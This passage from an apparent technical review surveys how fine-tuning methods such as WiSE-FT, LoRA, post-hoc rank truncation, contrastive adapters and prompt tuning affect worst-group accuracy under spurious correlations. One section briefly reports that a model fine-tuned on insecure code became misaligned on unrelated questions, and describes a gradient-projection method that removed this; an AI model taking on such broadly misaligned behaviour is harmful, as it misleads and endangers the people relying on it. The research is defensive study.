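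The approximation also changes what counts as an unseen direction. Kumar and colleagues note that the input dimension d then corresponds to the number of weights in the network. A ResNet-50 has almost 5,000 times as many weights as Waterbirds has training images, so nearly all directions are unseen, and every new photograph lies partly in them. This is as true of landbirds on land, a majority group, as of waterbirds on land, a minority group, so unseen directions alone do not explain why accuracy is so much lower on the minority groups.

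### Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Another way to limit the effect of fine-tuning is to undo part of it afterwards. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_pretrained + α θ_fine-tuned

Setting α to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Averaging needs no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of the two. The method requires a pretrained model that can already do the task, such as CLIP with the class names as its head. In one experiment with α = 0.8, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned one by 2.2 points on distribution shifts and stayed within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

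The available results by worst-group accuracy test only a limited version. Zhang and Ré kept the CLIP encoder frozen and averaged the zero-shot head with an ordinary probe:

| Encoder and benchmark | Zero-shot WGA (%) | Probe (%) | Averaged head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 36.6 | 7.9 | 49.8 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 74.0 | 11.9 | 85.6 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 25.7 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
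| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 62.1 | 28.3 | 80.0 |

In three of the four cases, the averaged head beat both of the heads it combined. This can happen when the two heads fail on different groups and each corrects some of the other's mistakes. In the remaining case, the averaged head matches the probe in both worst-group and average accuracy, which suggests that tuning put all or nearly all of the weight on the probe. On CelebA, the gain came with a drop of six to seven points in average accuracy relative to the probe. The researchers chose the settings using group labels in the validation data.

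On MetaShift, Zhu and colleagues report that the averaged head reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.2% with the ResNet-50 and 93.9% with the ViT-L/14, compared with 75.4% and 84.6% for ordinary probes.

When two classifiers share a frozen encoder, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores. These experiments therefore show that a zero-shot head can offset a probe's reliance on a shortcut, but they don't test whether averaging can repair a distorted encoder. Testing this would require fully fine-tuning a model on Waterbirds or CelebA, averaging all its weights with the pretrained ones, and measuring worst-group accuracy at several values of α.

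*StarFT* (2025) changes the encoder by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with an added loss meant to keep the model from becoming more dependent on spurious features. When the fine-tuned model classified Waterbirds images zero-shot, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 49.9 points, compared with 61.2 for the original CLIP model. The model never trained on Waterbirds, so this result reflects shortcuts brought from pretraining rather than those it would learn from a biased fine-tuning dataset.

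## Low-rank adaptation and other parameter-efficient methods

WiSE-FT keeps a model close to its pretrained state by undoing part of the fine-tuning afterwards. LoRA, adapters and prompt tuning instead restrict the fine-tuning itself by training only a small number of weights.

Training only a few weights could help or hurt accuracy on the worst group. A model with few trainable weights has less room to memorize the minority examples, so it may have to rely on features that work for every group. But it may also lack the capacity to learn unusual examples. Ding and colleagues point to pruning (removing weights from a network) and differentially private training (adding noise to the gradients) as precedents, since both can lower accuracy on underrepresented subgroups while overall accuracy stays high.

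LoRA could learn a shortcut even at a low rank. At rank 1, its correction to a weight matrix is a column vector b times a row vector a, so for an input x the output changes by b(a · x). The correction responds to one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction. That could be enough for the shortcut in Waterbirds, if a responds to water in the background and b moves the features toward "waterbird". Recognizing bills, feet and plumage probably takes more directions, so a very low rank might even favor the shortcut.

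Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning also have to allow for differences in ordinary accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that many earlier comparisons reporting equal accuracy used the same data to select and score models. With a separate selection set and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate. A small deficit on the worst group may therefore only mean that LoRA learned the task slightly less well.

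### LoRA and full fine-tuning across subgroups

Ding and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image models, ViT-Base (86 million weights) and the stronger Swin-v2-Large, and two language models with seven billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral. The image models predicted gender or age from photographs of faces, with race defining the subgroups. The language models detected hate speech, and the subgroups were the people it targeted, such as Buddhists or Christians. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall accuracy on every dataset, though some tasks needed a higher rank.

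LoRA showed no consistent harm relative to full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was generally about the same for both methods, and small differences on the religion data could favor one method with Llama 2 and the other with Mistral. LoRA's rank had little effect on overall accuracy or the differences between subgroups.

ViT-Base was an exception. With LoRA, it predicted age less accurately for Black faces, and its error rates in gender classification differed more between races. Both disadvantages disappeared with Swin-v2-Large on the same data. Pruning seems to differ, since earlier research found that its harm to subgroups persisted across model sizes.

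This is direct evidence that the adaptation method's effect can depend on the pretrained model. If LoRA replaces the linear probe in the interaction formula, the interaction on Black faces is negative, because LoRA gained more from the stronger model than full fine-tuning did. But Swin-v2-Large differs from ViT-Base in architecture and pretraining as well as in size, so we cannot attribute the change to the number of weights. The gap may also have closed partly because the stronger model left less room for improvement.

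The subgroups are also a poor test of spurious correlations. A person's race does not predict their gender, so a classifier cannot use it as a shortcut. A method could treat all these subgroups equally and still rely on the background in Waterbirds.

### A single word as a shortcut

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) created shortcuts by inserting dates, country names or HTML tags into the training texts of only one class. They then used LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64 to adapt language models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights. The datasets were IMDB film reviews, financial sentences, commonsense questions and short biographies.

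In the simplest test, every training text of one class contained one date and no text of the other class did. All 25,000 test texts, split evenly between the classes, then had a date inserted. The model assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had dates in training. It therefore classified at most 314 of the 12,500 texts in the other class correctly, a worst-group accuracy of at most about 2.5%.

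The training data in this test contained no counterexamples to the shortcut. Linear probes on Waterbirds also fell well below chance when the training set had no minority examples, so this test does not show a weakness specific to LoRA.

In most of their other experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy on test texts with the inserted words and on the same texts without them. The words still accompanied the right class, so the gap measures how much the shortcut helps when it is correct, not the harm from a wrong shortcut that worst-group accuracy would measure.

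The gap also has a low maximum, because only half of the texts in one class contained inserted words in the runs below. That is a quarter of the IMDB test set, so the gap there can be at most about 25 points. The commonsense questions have five possible answers, so the maximum for them is about 10 points.

The table gives the gap on IMDB when the inserted words made up 10% of a text's length (a "heavy" shortcut). The last column comes from an appendix with a few runs of full fine-tuning.

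| Model | Weights | LoRA, rank 1 (points) | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22M | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| OpenELM-270M | 270M | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335M | 11.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OpenELM-3B | 3B | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | not tested |

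At rank 1, the smallest model's gap is 20.1 points, about 80% of the maximum. Without the inserted words, the model would have classified at most about a fifth of those reviews correctly.

### The effect of rank

With the heavy shortcut, a higher rank reduced the gap on IMDB, mostly between ranks 1 and 16. With a "light" shortcut of one inserted word per text, a higher rank sometimes widened it. For Arctic-embed-l, the gap rose from 0.7 points at rank 1 to 3.0 at rank 64 with country names, and from 0.7 to 2.8 with HTML tags, but fell from 4.2 to 3.6 with dates.

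There are exceptions with the heavy shortcut too. On the financial sentences and the biographies, the smallest model had a gap at every rank except rank 1. On the commonsense questions, the smaller models stayed near the ten-point maximum at almost every rank.

Undertraining may explain much of the benefit of a higher rank. In the table above, the smallest model was trained for only 500 steps, and its gap at rank 64 was 7.0 points. After 30,000 steps, its gap was 5.3 points even at rank 1, and raising the rank to 64 reduced the gap by less than one point.

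In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) offers a theory of the rank effect. An inserted word changes a text's features along roughly one direction, so rank 1 is enough to capture it, while the real task needs many directions. According to the theory, when the shortcut is light, the inserted word alone brings the training loss close to its minimum, and extra rank only makes the model use the shortcut more cleanly. When the shortcut is heavy, the model soon learns all it can from the inserted words, and extra rank helps it learn the task.

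The main comparison poses a difficulty for the theory because light and heavy shortcuts appeared in the same share of training texts. In both cases, half of one class had no inserted words, so the model had equal reason to learn the real task. Mateos Salles presents the theory as a set of consistent assumptions, not as a formal proof.

### Did LoRA cause the problem?

The full fine-tuning results do not support singling out LoRA. Full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 64 had fairly similar gaps for the three smallest models, but full fine-tuning had a much larger gap than LoRA at any rank for both models with three billion weights.

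In the two OpenELM models, the effect of the fine-tuning method may depend on model size. From the smaller model to the larger, the gap fell by half a point under LoRA at rank 64 but rose by 13 points under full fine-tuning. This is the direction the pessimistic view predicts, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset. The appendix also does not specify how many words the texts contained in these runs, and it describes no separate hyperparameter tuning for full fine-tuning, which often needs a lower learning rate than LoRA.

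The experiments also do not show that larger models resist the shortcut. The gap under LoRA generally shrank with model size on IMDB, but a better classifier makes fewer mistakes for an inserted word to correct, so it could have a small gap and still follow the word when it is misleading. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model also had a gap of 12.3 points with a heavy shortcut, far more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

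### LoRA and linear probing on the same encoder

The thesis also compares LoRA with a linear probe. Mateos Salles adapted the image encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/32 to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own artificial patch, added to a varying share of its training pictures. The table shows how much higher accuracy was on test pictures with the matching patches than on those without them.

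| Share of training pictures with a patch | LoRA, rank 1 (points) | LoRA, rank 64 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 77.2 | 87.8 | 16.7 |

LoRA depended on the patches slightly less than the probe did when at least a quarter of the pictures had no patch, but it did far worse when every picture had one. Its gap of 87.8 points in that case means its accuracy on pictures without patches was at most 12.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Apparently, either the encoder had stopped producing features useful for recognizing the objects or the head had stopped using them. The probe, whose encoder was frozen, had a much smaller gap.

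Freezing the encoder therefore protected the classifier best when the shortcut was perfect, while a low LoRA rank gave little protection.

In another experiment, Mateos Salles applied LoRA to the whole CLIP model and trained it to match each picture with a caption naming its class. The gap was usually below 0.1 points, even when every training picture had a patch. Mateos Salles attributes this to the captions, which do not mention the patches and so give the image features a fixed target. Another possible reason is that CLIP could already classify these pictures by matching them to captions, so training started from a working classifier, as in LP-FT, and there was less error for the shortcut to reduce.

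None of these patch tests paired a picture with another class's patch, so a small gap does not prove that a model would ignore a misleading patch. The thesis includes such a test for text classifiers, where 70% of the training texts contained a word inserted for their class. In eight settings where most of the inserted words remained after the training texts were rewritten, adding the opposite class's word produced the intended wrong prediction in 62% to 85% of cases.

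### Removing part of the weight change after training

LoRA limits the rank of the weight change before training starts. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) instead fully fine-tune a model and reduce the rank afterwards. For each weight matrix, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the change ΔW.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write ΔW as a sum of rank-1 pieces, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each piece responds to the input direction vᵢ and adds to the output direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ.
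3. Keep the strongest pieces and discard the rest.
4. Add what remains to the pretrained weights.

A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has up to 1,024 such pieces. Keeping 10% leaves 103, so the final change has a rank similar to that of a fairly large LoRA. The model is not trained any further.

Sun and Troitskii tested this on language models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion weights. They used CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and QQP (finding duplicate questions). In all but CivilComments, the shortcut was word overlap between the two texts in an example. They measured the difference in accuracy between examples where the shortcut was right and those where it was wrong.

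Truncation reduced this group gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The largest reduction, about threefold, was for the smallest model on CivilComments. The abstract gives a reduction of up to fivefold (80%) on that dataset, but the 68% in the results section is the safer figure.

They also ran several controls on CivilComments:

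| What they tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the strongest pieces | the gap falls well before accuracy does |
| Keeping the weakest pieces | accuracy collapses faster than the gap shrinks |
| Keeping random pieces | between the two |
| Training with LoRA at ranks 16 to 256 | gap and accuracy close to full fine-tuning |

The LoRA row is the most direct evidence on whether training fewer weights protects the worst group. LoRA did not match the accuracy of full fine-tuning with a clearly smaller gap on any of the three models. At low ranks the gap was sometimes smaller, but only because the model had not learned the task as well. Truncation beat LoRA at every model size, although its lead narrowed as the models grew.

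Sun and Troitskii suggest that full fine-tuning puts the main patterns of the task into the strongest components of the weight update and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, into the rest. In their account, LoRA does not separate the two because it has to fit both into a few directions from the start.

The results do not establish this explanation. The best truncations kept only 5% to 20% of the pieces, but the strengths were spread so evenly that 73% to 78% of the pieces were needed to reach 90% of the sum of squared strengths. Truncation therefore discarded much of the weight change, which moves the model back toward its pretrained state. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from this move. Scaling down the entire change by a constant factor, as WiSE-FT does, would be a useful control.

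They describe the method as needing no group labels. The truncation itself doesn't need them, but they chose how many pieces to keep by measuring the gap on validation data with known groups. A user without group labels would need another way to choose that number.

In a test on IMDB, every negative training review began with the same marker, which made the marker a perfect shortcut. On test data where the marker was equally common in both classes, the fine-tuned model was 51% accurate, with a gap of 83 points between examples where the marker was helpful and those where it was misleading. If the two kinds of example are equally frequent, accuracy on the misleading ones was about 10% (51 − 83/2). Keeping 5% of the pieces raised accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to 4 points. But the pretrained model was already 88% accurate, so truncation helped here only by undoing the fine-tuning.

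### A shortcut in the strongest direction

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about where a shortcut is stored. They prove that under certain assumptions it lies in the strongest piece of a LoRA update. If u₁ and v₁ are that piece's output and input directions, and u_S and v_S are those of the shortcut, then

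|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (s√q) − a term that shrinks with more data

Here s is the average strength of the shortcut in the training gradients, m is the strength of the task, and q is the number of directions over which the task is spread. A value of 1 means the directions match exactly. If the shortcut is five times as strong as the task and the task is spread over 16 directions, then ignoring the last term, the bound is 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9.

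The proof assumes that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction on every training example, and much more strongly than the task does. This assumption fits the experiments, in which a trait is present throughout the training set. In one experiment, a model trained on insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated questions.

The GRASP method first trains a LoRA in the usual way to find u₁ and v₁. It then discards that LoRA and trains a new one, removing the part of each gradient that lies along u₁v₁ᵀ. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

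The identity cue in CivilComments is much weaker, so only some examples favor the shortcut and training pushes the model only slightly toward it. The theorem is not informative in that case. Both papers can therefore be right about their own settings, but neither supports a general rule that shortcuts are in the strongest or the weakest directions. Removing the weakest directions from a model like the one trained on insecure code might leave the unwanted trait in place.

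### Contrastive adapters

Parameter-efficient methods can also leave the encoder untouched and train a small network on its output. Zhang and Ré call such a network an adapter, although it sits after the encoder and not inside its layers. It has two layers and turns a feature vector u into

f(u) = W₂ᵀ max(0, W₁ᵀu)

The classifier then picks the class whose text embedding is closest to f(u). The encoder never changes, but unlike a linear probe, the adapter can transform the features nonlinearly.

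Zhang and Ré first tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks without further training. The largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 80.7 points, for a CLIP ResNet-50 on Living-17 (86.7% average, 6.0% worst-group). They observed that when a model does badly on one group, that group's features tend to lie far from those of other groups in the same class.

Ordinary training of an adapter does not always bring these groups together. Zhang and Ré therefore added a contrastive loss, which compares examples with each other. It starts from an example u that the zero-shot classifier gets wrong. The positives p are examples of the same class that it gets right, and the negatives n are the nearest examples from other classes. After scaling the adapter's outputs to length 1, the loss for u is the average over its positives of

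−ln [ exp(f(u) · f(p)/τ) / (exp(f(u) · f(p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(f(u) · f(n)/τ)) ]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one negative. If u has a similarity of 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative, the loss is 6.0. If training reverses the two similarities, it falls to 0.002.

Zhang and Ré combined this with the ordinary classification loss, for which they trained the adapter on equal numbers of examples that the zero-shot classifier got right and wrong. The table compares worst-group accuracy for three ways of training on the same frozen encoders. Training for the balanced linear head upsamples the smaller groups, using the zero-shot classifier's mistakes in place of group labels.

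| CLIP ResNet-50 → ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | Living-17 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 → 78.4 | 36.1 → 36.7 | 70.7 → 82.7 |
| Balanced linear head | 51.3 → 65.9 | 89.6 → 83.7 | 44.0 → 78.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 → 86.9 | 90.0 → 84.6 | 62.0 → 80.0 |

With the ResNet-50 on CelebA, changing only the adapter's training method raised worst-group accuracy from 36.1% to 90.0%. The ordinarily trained adapter did worse than zero-shot classification (74.0%), even though it had only about 1% as many weights as the encoder. On this benchmark, the training objective and the balance of the examples mattered more than the number of trainable weights.

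The balanced linear head helps separate those two influences. On CelebA it came within a point of the contrastive adapter for both encoders, so balancing probably accounts for most of the gain there. On Waterbirds it was more than 20 points behind, which suggests that the nonlinear adapter and the contrastive loss also helped. On Living-17, where the groups are nearly equal in size, the ordinary adapter did best of the three.

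The larger encoder improved the contrastive adapter by only 3.2 points on Waterbirds and made it worse on CelebA. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the ViT-L/14 changes the architecture as well as the size, but the gain was also small between two vision transformers. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.1% with ViT-B/16 to 86.9% with ViT-L/14. PPA, Zhu and colleagues' method, showed a similarly small gain on the same two encoders.

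Contrastive adapters also need few training examples. With 100 Waterbirds images, only one of them from the smallest group, the adapter's worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points above zero-shot classification. A ResNet-50 trained with a leading group robustness method scored 17.6 points below it. The adapter benefited from CLIP's much larger pretraining set, so the difference does not come only from training fewer weights. Zhang and Ré also chose their settings using group labels in the validation data.

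### Separate low-rank corrections for different features

Ordinary LoRA adds one correction to each weight matrix, which can mix core and spurious features. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, train several corrections and let a written instruction set the strength of each:

W + Σ g(instruction) × correction, with every g between 0 and 1

In a film-genre task, for example, one correction is meant for the plot and another for the look of the poster. An instruction to focus on the plot should strengthen the first and weaken the second.

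The training target is the true label when the instruction favors core features and the label associated with the shortcut when it favors the shortcut. The method therefore requires someone to identify the shortcut and construct labels for it, which ordinary LoRA does not.

Chung and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted probability of the target responded to small changes in each g. With instructions to focus on core features, the response was 0.184 for core corrections and 0.071 for spurious ones. With instructions to ignore core features, it was 0.069 for core corrections and 0.153 for spurious ones. These differences mostly disappeared when they assigned the corrections to features at random.

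These numbers show that the instructions control the trained corrections. The model may still use the shortcut, though, because the frozen pretrained weights can pass on the shortcut feature even when its g is zero.

In a better test, Chung and colleagues removed the spurious features from the inputs and checked whether predictions stayed the same. Full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA were both unstable, while FiLoRA's predictions changed much less. This again suggests that LoRA alone does not prevent reliance on shortcuts. They measured stability and loss of performance, but not worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmarks.

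### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning can train fewer weights than LoRA, but tuned prompts can still pick up spurious correlations. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in CLIP. The researchers use the model's own zero-shot recognition to identify the spurious attribute in each training image instead of labeling it by hand. Their method improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift.

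*Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that its method had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than the methods it was compared with, including deep feature reweighting. The method also narrowed the gap with ordinary training in average accuracy. These results depended on group labels, because early stopping was based on worst-group accuracy on validation data. Zhu and colleagues have also extended PPA to prompt tuning and adapters.

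In all three cases, the researchers added a correction for group imbalance or for the shortcut instead of relying on the small number of trained weights. Anyone using LoRA or prompt tuning to save memory should therefore still measure worst-group accuracy and expect to need the same remedies as with full fine-tuning.
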